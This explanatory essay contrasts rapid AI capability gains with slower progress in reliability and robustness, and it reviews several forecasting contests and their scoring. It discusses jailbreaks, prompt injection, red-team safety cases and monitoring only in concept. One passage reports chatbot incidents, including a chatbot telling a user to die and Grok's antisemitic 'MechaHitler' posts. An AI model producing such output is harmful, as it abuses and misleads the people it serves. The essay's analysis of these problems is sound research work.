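# Fast capability gains, slower reliability and robustness gains, and what they imply for safety-plan timelines

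## What is being compared: capability, reliability and robustness

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks with little supervision. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Their scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science have risen quickly since about 2020, but some of their faults have declined more slowly. Models still hallucinate, meaning they present false or unsupported statements as fact, and people still find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

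AI capability has tended to beat forecasts, while known failures have lasted past the dates by which people hoped to be rid of them. In a 2021 forecasting contest, for example, entrants guessed too low on tests of capability and too high on a test of robustness. This contrast matters for safety plans, which set out how developers and governments intend to make AI safe, including what must work by when. Some people conclude that if a plan needs AI systems to be dependably ethical within a few years, we should trust its dates less, because that kind of progress has tended to come late.

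The two halves of that argument rest on different measurements. Capability forecasts are usually about the best score any model will reach on a test, while complaints about jailbreaks are about the worst behaviour a determined attacker can elicit. These two measures could stay far apart for years even if the technology were improving evenly, so it matters which one a piece of evidence describes.

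### Best, typical and worst performance

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out three ways to score a model that is asked each question in several equivalent wordings: credit the question if at least one answer is right, take the average over all the wordings, or credit the question only if every answer is right. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to work out how much it owes customers in refunds, based on their messages and the shop's policy. Staff test the model on 100 requests with known answers, each written in ten equivalent wordings. The model gets 60 requests right in every wording and ten wrong in every wording. On each of the other 30, it gets some wordings right and others wrong, with 200 of the 300 answers correct overall. Its score is 90, 80 or 60 per cent under the three rules, respectively.

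The 90 per cent is a measure of capability, what a system can do at or near its best. Because the answer is an exact sum of money, luck cannot explain many of the successes, and even one correct answer in ten is fair evidence that the model is able to handle the request. (With a yes-or-no question it would be no evidence at all, since ten coin tosses nearly always include a hit.)

The 80 per cent is closer to reliability, which is how dependably a system does in ordinary use what it is able to do. It is only an approximation, because real customers do not send the 100 requests, or use the ten wordings, equally often. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses software engineers' definition of reliability: the probability of providing the required service without failure, during future use, under stated conditions. To calculate the probability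 of failure, one multiplies the frequency of each kind of request by the model's failure rate on that kind, then adds the results. Suppose the model fails on 1 per cent of ordinary returns and 20 per cent of claims for damaged goods. In a clothing shop where nine messages in ten concern ordinary returns and the rest concern damaged goods, it fails on 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per cent of messages. In a glassware shop with the proportions reversed, the same model fails on 18.1 per cent, about six times the rate in the clothing shop.

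Robustness is how well behaviour holds up when inputs change. The 60 per cent measures it for innocent changes of wording. Adversarial robustness is how well behaviour holds up when someone chooses the inputs to cause failure. For example, a customer who wants money that the shop does not owe might try many messages, keeping whatever seems to help. Suppose testers play that customer for an hour on each request and get a wrong sum on 80 of the 100. The attack success rate is then 80 per cent, and the attack fails on the other 20 requests. The rate depends on the time allowed as much as on the model, and testers given a week for each request would probably succeed on more of them.

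Not all researchers define these terms this way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) counts robustness as one component of reliability and leaves out deliberate attacks entirely, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including attacks by malicious users. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. The refund model, for example, might apply an unfair policy consistently, however much pressure it is under, and continue to cheat customers.

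A model can improve in one of these properties without improving in the others. The table gives invented scores, in per cent, for the original refund model and three possible successors.

| Version of the model | Right in at least one wording | Average over wordings | Right in all ten wordings | Right after an hour of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Handles eight new requests, but in only one wording each | 98 | 80.8 | 60 | 20 |
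| Steadier on the 30 requests where it wavered (nine wordings in ten right) | 90 | 87 | 60 | 20 |
| Hardened against attack | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 |

The version that handles eight new requests would score much higher on any test that rewards the best attempt, but customers would hardly notice the difference. The hardened version would matter a great deal to the shop's accountant but wouldn't change any ordinary score. The properties may well tend to rise together in practice, but researchers need to test whether they do. *AgentPerturb* (2026) recommends measuring robustness directly in the setting that matters rather than inferring it from general capability.

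### What it would mean to solve a failure

A promise to "solve" jailbreaks or hallucinations is hard to score until someone defines "solved". In the strictest sense, it means the failure never happens, whatever anyone types. The shop can have that kind of guarantee for some things. If a few lines of ordinary code cap every payment at £100, the model cannot pay out £101. But that guarantee comes from the code around the model, and developers are much more cautious about the model's own reading of free text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in web pages or emails that an AI system reads while working, as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

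A failure may also count as solved when it happens below a stated rate. Aviation, for example, has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the technical article, that AI systems acting alone where the stakes are high need three to five "nines" (99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy). They expect each further nine to be about as hard to achieve as the last, because each one requires removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures. If they are right, steady progress from 80 to 90 per cent is a poor guide to when a system will reach 99.9.

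The most modest sense is economic: the failure remains possible, but exploiting it takes more effort than it is worth to an attacker. OpenAI describes its own aim as continuously raising the cost of exploitation. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might gather evidence for this kind of claim. A red team, a group assigned to attack the system, tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer plots how many requests each member gets through against the time spent. The developer then uses those curves to argue that the expected harm stays below a chosen threshold. In the shop, if it takes three hours to talk the model out of £15, few thieves will bother. But if the first thief posts the winning message online, others can reuse it with almost no effort.

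A system with a low failure rate can still be easy to attack. The rate measures how often the system fails on inputs that nobody designed to make it fail, but an attacker who finds the one message in 10,000 that works can send it again.

Even without attackers, a failure rate that looks small can still produce many failures. At a billion uses a day, one failure in 10,000 means 100,000 failures a day, or about 70 a minute. Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of failure, since a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a clumsy sentence. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem in advance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas models in service handle billions a day. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly drawn queries has about a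 90 per cent chance (0.9999^1,000) of showing no failures. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent and representative trials without a failure. Jones and colleagues also give each query its own probability of eliciting the unwanted behaviour, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small sample will probably miss.

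### Built-in ethics and self-monitoring

Built-in ethics means ethical judgement and restraint that training has put into the model itself. It excludes filters that block certain outputs, programs that watch for misuse and people who approve decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes alignment, which means creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, from control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. Alignment is close to ethics but not the same, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the intentions and values in question may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If the shop's owner instructed the refund model to hide customers' legal rights, a model aligned with the owner would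 comply, and one with built-in ethics would decline.

Self-monitoring is a model's ability to notice and report its own errors or rule-breaking. It partly overlaps with what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability, a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, which they divide into calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. It discriminates well if it is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A refund model that reported 80 per cent confidence every time, and was right 80 per cent of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help the manager decide which refunds to check. Noticing a broken rule requires more than these two skills, because a model can carry out a forbidden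 action competently and be rightly confident that it will succeed.

One good answer to a moral question is evidence that the model is capable of telling right from wrong in that instance. A plan that relies on built-in ethics needs much more than that, because it relies less on the outside checks that would otherwise catch a lapse. Typical-case performance determines how much harm ordinary use does. Worst-case performance matters because some people benefit when a model's restraint fails, and because some failures are irreversible.

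Adding self-monitoring helps, but the monitoring must also be reliable and robust. If the model errs once in 100 requests and flags nine errors out of ten, one request in 1,000 goes wrong without a warning, or a million a day at a billion requests a day. The nine-in-ten rate also holds only for errors like those in the test. A message that misleads the model about the refund may also mislead it about whether it has made an error. Plans that use several independent safeguards in sequence, which engineers call defence in depth, can tolerate weaker ethics inside the model, provided that the safeguards do not all fail on the same input.

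### Benchmarks, forecasts and time horizons

Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers run each model on the same tasks and usually report the share it gets right. The shop's 100 requests are a small benchmark. Fixed tasks let testers compare this year's model with last year's, but they become less informative as models approach full marks or if the questions leak into training data and inflate the scores.

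How well a test score predicts performance in daily use depends on the choice of tasks. Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults, which favour hard and suspicious cases, from tests meant to estimate how often failures will occur, which need cases in the proportions that users send. The number of faults removed can be a poor guide to reliability. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Measuring worst-case behaviour requires a third kind of test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the AI engineering consortium MLCommons, describes a paired test in which evaluators put the same hazards to the same system, first in plain prompts and then under adversarial pressure, and measure the drop in its grade. Casper and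 colleagues warn that a system's worst-case risks in the real world are still hard to predict with current methods.

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes instead of giving a single guess. Suppose a forecaster predicts the best average score that any model will reach on the refund benchmark by next June. She might give a median of 88 per cent, meaning that she thinks a higher and a lower result equally likely, and an 80 per cent credible interval of 83 to 94, meaning that she thinks the result has an 80 per cent chance of falling in that range. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about one result in five will still fall outside such intervals, so a single miss is weaker evidence of poor judgement than repeated misses on the same side. If each interval leaves a 10 per cent chance of a higher result and the questions are independent, the chance of three results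 in a row above their intervals is one in a thousand. Questions about AI are seldom independent, however, because one better training method can raise every score at once.

Percentages stop at 100 and do not show how hard the tasks were. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, therefore also reports a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled people attempt the tasks, most of them in software, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. The model then tries each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that falls from likely success on short tasks to likely failure on long ones, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent. A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty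 of the task, and the model often finishes much sooner than a person would. METR (2026) set out to correct the misreading that such a horizon means the model can work alone for four hours.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has an 80 per cent horizon of one hour and a 99 per cent horizon of less than two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could swing the result. However, it expects horizons at higher success rates to lengthen on a similar trend to those at 50 and 80 per cent. In that case, dependable performance would trail best performance by a roughly constant delay. If horizons doubled every four months, models would take a little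 over two years to go from 50 to 99 per cent success on four-hour tasks.

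## Forecasts of AI capability and how they were scored

Showing that AI has beaten expectations requires forecasts that were written down in advance, with a date and a way to score them. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2021. Many were too low, some were close, and a few were too high. Their accuracy depended heavily on who made them and which tests they covered.

### The Hypermind contest

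In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest that covered both capability and robustness. He asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for the four years, or about $80 per participant ($20 for each yearly question).

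Three of the benchmarks measure capability. MATH consists of competition problems for which the system must write its own answer, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Something Something v2 tests whether a system recognises what is happening in short videos. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, measures how often a classifier still correctly identifies the object in a small image after an attacker has slightly altered the image. The table compares the forecasters' central estimates for June 2022 with the results, in per cent.

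| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (robustness) | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |

On MATH, the best score when the contest opened was 6.9 per cent, and the forecasters expected it to rise by 5.8 points in the first year. It rose by 43.4 points, about seven and a half times as much, to almost the 52 per cent they had predicted for 2025. The MATH and MMLU results both fell above the forecasters' 90 per cent credible intervals. If the intervals were well calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside them would be about 5 per cent.

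Nearly all of the gain on MATH came from a single model, Minerva, which Google released on the day the question closed. Minerva is a language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. The same forecasters' estimate for June 2023 would still have been too low, because it was only 21 per cent and Minerva had already passed that. When progress comes in jumps, the size of a forecast's error on any one date depends partly on luck.

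Poor forecasting could also explain the misses. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which would make surprises look bigger than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, with no limit on the range. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. Steinhardt had found the contest's MATH forecasts surprisingly high when he first saw them. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have guessed lower than the contest's forecasters, although nobody had collected the researchers' guesses in advance.

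Robustness was the only one of the four results to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety properties were improving slowly while capabilities improved quickly. A single benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the shortfall was 3.8 points, not much larger than the amount by which the video result beat its forecast. The robustness result was towards the edge of the forecasters' distribution but inside their 90 per cent interval.

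The contest has another weakness as a comparison of capability with robustness. MATH and MMLU test language models, whereas the other two benchmarks test machine vision, and both vision results were close to the forecasts. The forecasters may simply have underrated language models. In that case, they might also have guessed too low on a robustness test for language models, but the contest did not include one.

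By the following summer, some people were forecasting much better. Steinhardt had published his own predictions in July 2022, and the June 2023 results fell well within his predicted ranges. OpenAI's researchers reached 69.6 per cent on MATH with a version of GPT-4, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He judged that the crowd on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and score forecasts, had done slightly better than he had. If anything, the crowd came to expect too much in mathematics. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast for June 2023 is 76.3 per cent and the lower quartile is 70.7, both above the result.

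Hypermind's forecasters were badly wrong about MMLU for a second time. Their median forecast for 2023 was 72.5 per cent when Steinhardt publicly pointed out that combining two published methods would probably already reach 74.2. GPT-4 set the actual score, which was far outside their forecast distribution.

The rules of a question can determine whether a forecast turns out too high or too low. The MATH question barred calculators and certain kinds of training data. The OpenAI paper that set the official record of 69.6 per cent also described a method that reached about 78 per cent, but it used training data that the rules did not allow. If that result had counted, Metaculus's median would have been slightly too low instead of too high. A few weeks after the deadline, other researchers reported 84.3 per cent for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. A forecaster who took "AI" to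 mean a model with its usual tools could reasonably object that the official score was too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger exercise ran from June to October 2022, around the time of Minerva's release. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of those fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with proven records of accurate prediction. The organisers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy, because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

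By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) concludes that both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. Besides MATH and MMLU, the questions covered QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

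| Outcome | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts may have been unlucky rather than badly wrong. Events with a 25 per cent probability should happen one time in four, and the four results were far from independent, so a single piece of bad luck could explain all four misses. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters, who gave the Olympiad result about a 1 in 43 chance.

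Minerva appeared while participants were entering their first forecasts, which may explain part of the difference between the groups. At that stage the superforecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that the MATH score would exceed 55 per cent in 2024, even though it was about to reach 50.3 per cent. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, and Steinhardt thought many experts might already have heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their estimates later in the tournament but remained below the experts.

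Superforecasters were no worse than experts overall. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters were far too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that draw carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 and 0.32 million tonnes respectively that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Because the same people were too pessimistic about AI, a general habit of caution is unlikely to explain the AI results.

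Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the comparison is less informative about the AI forecasts than about the tournament as a whole. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule.

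### Forecasts for 2025

The pattern was much less clear in 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts of that year's progress from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The table gives the best scores when the survey opened (including those of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024), the median forecast for the end of 2025, and the outcome. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that the model starts from, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

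| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

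The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Epoch AI also called it fairly close on OSWorld when the best known score was 66.3 per cent, but that score was later corrected to 72.6 per cent, which makes the forecast 12.6 points too low. On Cybench it was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had ignored the existing Cybench trend, and others had assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their models look good at hacking. The RE-Bench result may understate what was possible, because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models may not have been tried.

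On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress. They expected a gain of 16.3 points, and models gained 9.2. They had sensible reasons to expect more. Companies were competing to do well on this benchmark, the tasks suited the new reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), and benchmark scores often approach their ceiling quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores had not come closer to 90 per cent, since 87 per cent of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

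The organisers recruited these forecasters mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Almost three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI suspects that they expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world. Their accuracy therefore shows that by 2025 people who expected very fast progress could predict benchmark scores fairly well, but it does not vindicate the experts of 2022.

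The forecasters did worse on questions that were not about benchmarks. They expected the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2 per cent when the figure was about 0.6 per cent.

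In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then advance to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. Early in 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It calculated a pace for each quantitative prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 0.65. At that pace, two years of progress in the scenario would take about three years in reality.

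That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group first averaged within categories to keep that topic from dominating, which gave results from 0.58 to 0.66. A plain average of all 15 gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. All of these values are below 1, and most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

The weakest result was again on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted, and its valuation was lower. The 80 per cent time horizon on coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error. Both figures are correct, so critics can cite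 the comparison with the published graph and defenders can cite the comparison with the model.

*AI 2027* also made some rare forecasts about reliability and safety. It predicted that the AI agents of 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. The AI Futures Project later judged this broadly accurate, though it thought coding agents had possibly been slightly more reliable than expected. *AI 2027* also predicted that 2025 would bring no unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. A possible counterexample came in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced antisemitic posts. The AI Futures Project could not decide whether to count it, because users had provoked some of that behaviour.

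### Forecasts for 2026

Expert forecasts for 2026 began to look low before the year started. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

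The four-year miss amounts to about three problems. A reader commented that the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The forecast was still too low, but these small numbers make the episode a poor measure of how much AI had improved.

In April and May 2026 LEAP's organisers asked participants to forecast the best 80 per cent time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, a question that is easier to compare with other evidence. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR published a result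 of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. This exceeded the public's median almost eight months before the end of the year and was less than half an hour below the other two medians.

The experts' answer implies a doubling about every seven months, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings and the survey opened about 8.4 months before the end of the year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, reports the same average rate since 2019. More recent models had been improving faster. If the panel had assumed a doubling every four months, it would have forecast about 6.4 hours.

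The experts' longer-range forecast was even slower. Their median date for an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours was 2030, but a horizon of 1.5 hours that doubled every seven months would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Either they expected progress to slow sharply or many of them did not calculate what that trend implied. Superforecasters, who had been the more sceptical group in 2022, forecast 2028.

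Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026 in January and scored them twice before the year ended. At the time, the longest 50 per cent time horizon was about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but because progress seemed to be speeding up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after the previous record-holder. She now guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

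Her evidence was weaker than the jump from five hours to 12 suggests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to find the model's limits. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In May METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

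METR's researchers responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older doubling time of seven months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

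With six weeks of the year left, 27 hours was close to the January median that Cotra had abandoned and far short of 100 hours. The comparison is rough because the new tasks are harder, the measurements cover only public models, and she had in mind the kind of task in the older set. Still, her January forecast may have been more accurate than the revision she made after one noisy measurement, even though the trend was faster than the one she had started from.

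In August, again on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored ten qualitative predictions from the same January list. The predictions came in pairs of an easier task, which she had given AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one, which she had given about a 20 per cent chance. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. Claude models had finished Pokémon games, and several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. She also thought AI could probably make a passable simple story game from a paragraph of instructions. Among the harder tasks, she considered writing a publishable mathematics paper achieved "in spirit", because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, although people who read the results doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal.

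No AI system had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra was unsure whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She expected AI agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgement to matter a great deal on a project as large as a wedding. She judged that making a short film, like organising the wedding, was not yet achieved but on track. Overall, she estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted.

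By a simple count, AI progress was at most slightly ahead of Cotra's forecasts. She gave five tasks an 80 per cent chance and five a 20 per cent chance, which implies about five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly. By mid-August there were three or four, depending on how strictly one judges the mathematics paper. Mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, games were a little ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

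### Tasks with answers that can be checked

Mathematics and coding have both progressed fast, and in both a computer can check many of the answers. Developers can therefore train models on them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures of capability sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It adds that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have had the same boost. If so, the most surprised forecasters may have been those asked about the tasks best suited to the new training.

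METR's November tests give some support to this idea. They included tasks that call for judgement, and models improved on those too, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring arguments is closer to ethical judgement than fixing software is, so a forecast that underestimated the speed of progress in software is weak evidence that forecasts about machine ethics will do the same.

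Results from inside AI companies have strengthened both sides of the argument over how fast AI is improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports staff estimates of how often agents completed real research tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these and similar data to argue that popular forecasts badly overestimate AI in ordinary work, and that the gap has been widening. His case about the level of capability is strong, because an agent that fails more than half the time on three-hour tasks at OpenAI is far from the 27 hours that METR measured on its own tasks.

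Naam's claim about the rate of growth is less secure. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at that modest success rate, the length of task they could manage had more than doubled in seven months. Naam uses a stricter standard, the length of task agents could complete with 80 per cent success, which grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. These findings can both be true if agents' ability to finish long tasks occasionally is improving faster than their ability to finish shorter ones reliably.

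At Anthropic, by contrast, the estimated acceleration was larger than expected. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI had sped up the company's own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports their estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

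This result also affects the assessment of *AI 2027*, which predicted that AI would speed up the software side of AI research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. Early that year, its authors judged progress to be behind that pace. The prediction concerns AI's contribution to research, while this result measures the growth of test scores, but Zvi thinks reality had moved several months ahead of the scenario. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he describes how the AI Futures Project, which had pushed its predicted dates back during 2025, brought them forward again after METR's findings. Outsiders cannot fully check those findings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

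### Who was too slow, and why it is hard to generalise

Forecasts were most clearly too low in 2021 and 2022, when superforecasters and paid generalists underestimated language models on mathematics and exam questions. People who followed the field closely were doing better by 2023, at least on one-year forecasts. In 2025 the AI Digest's volunteers were right about some benchmarks, too low on others and too high on SWE-bench Verified, while *AI 2027* predicted too much progress. In 2026 the LEAP panel also underestimated progress, although the seven-month trend and its recent acceleration were already public.

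These forecasts differ partly because of who was asked. Volunteers who read an AI newsletter tend to expect fast progress, as do people who write scenarios about superintelligence in 2027. A panel that includes economists and policy researchers will usually give later dates. Citing the 2022 tournament can therefore suggest that forecasters underestimate AI, and citing *AI 2027* can suggest that they overestimate it, even when every number is reported accurately. Following the same people over several years, as LEAP's organisers are doing, would be more informative than comparing different groups.

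When benchmark scores are low, forecasts are also more likely to be far too low than far too high. A record score cannot fall, so a forecast can be too high only by as much as the gain it predicts. When the MATH record was 6.9 per cent, a forecast of 12.7 could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, where the record was 71.7 per cent, a forecast of 88 could be up to 16.3 points too high or 12 too low. People like to forecast new benchmarks, which usually start with low scores because researchers design them to be hard for existing models. Even unbiased forecasters would therefore make some very large underestimates and hardly any very large overestimates. This cannot explain why results landed above the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals, which should already allow for such jumps, but it is a reason to give those intervals more weight than the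 size of the gap in points.

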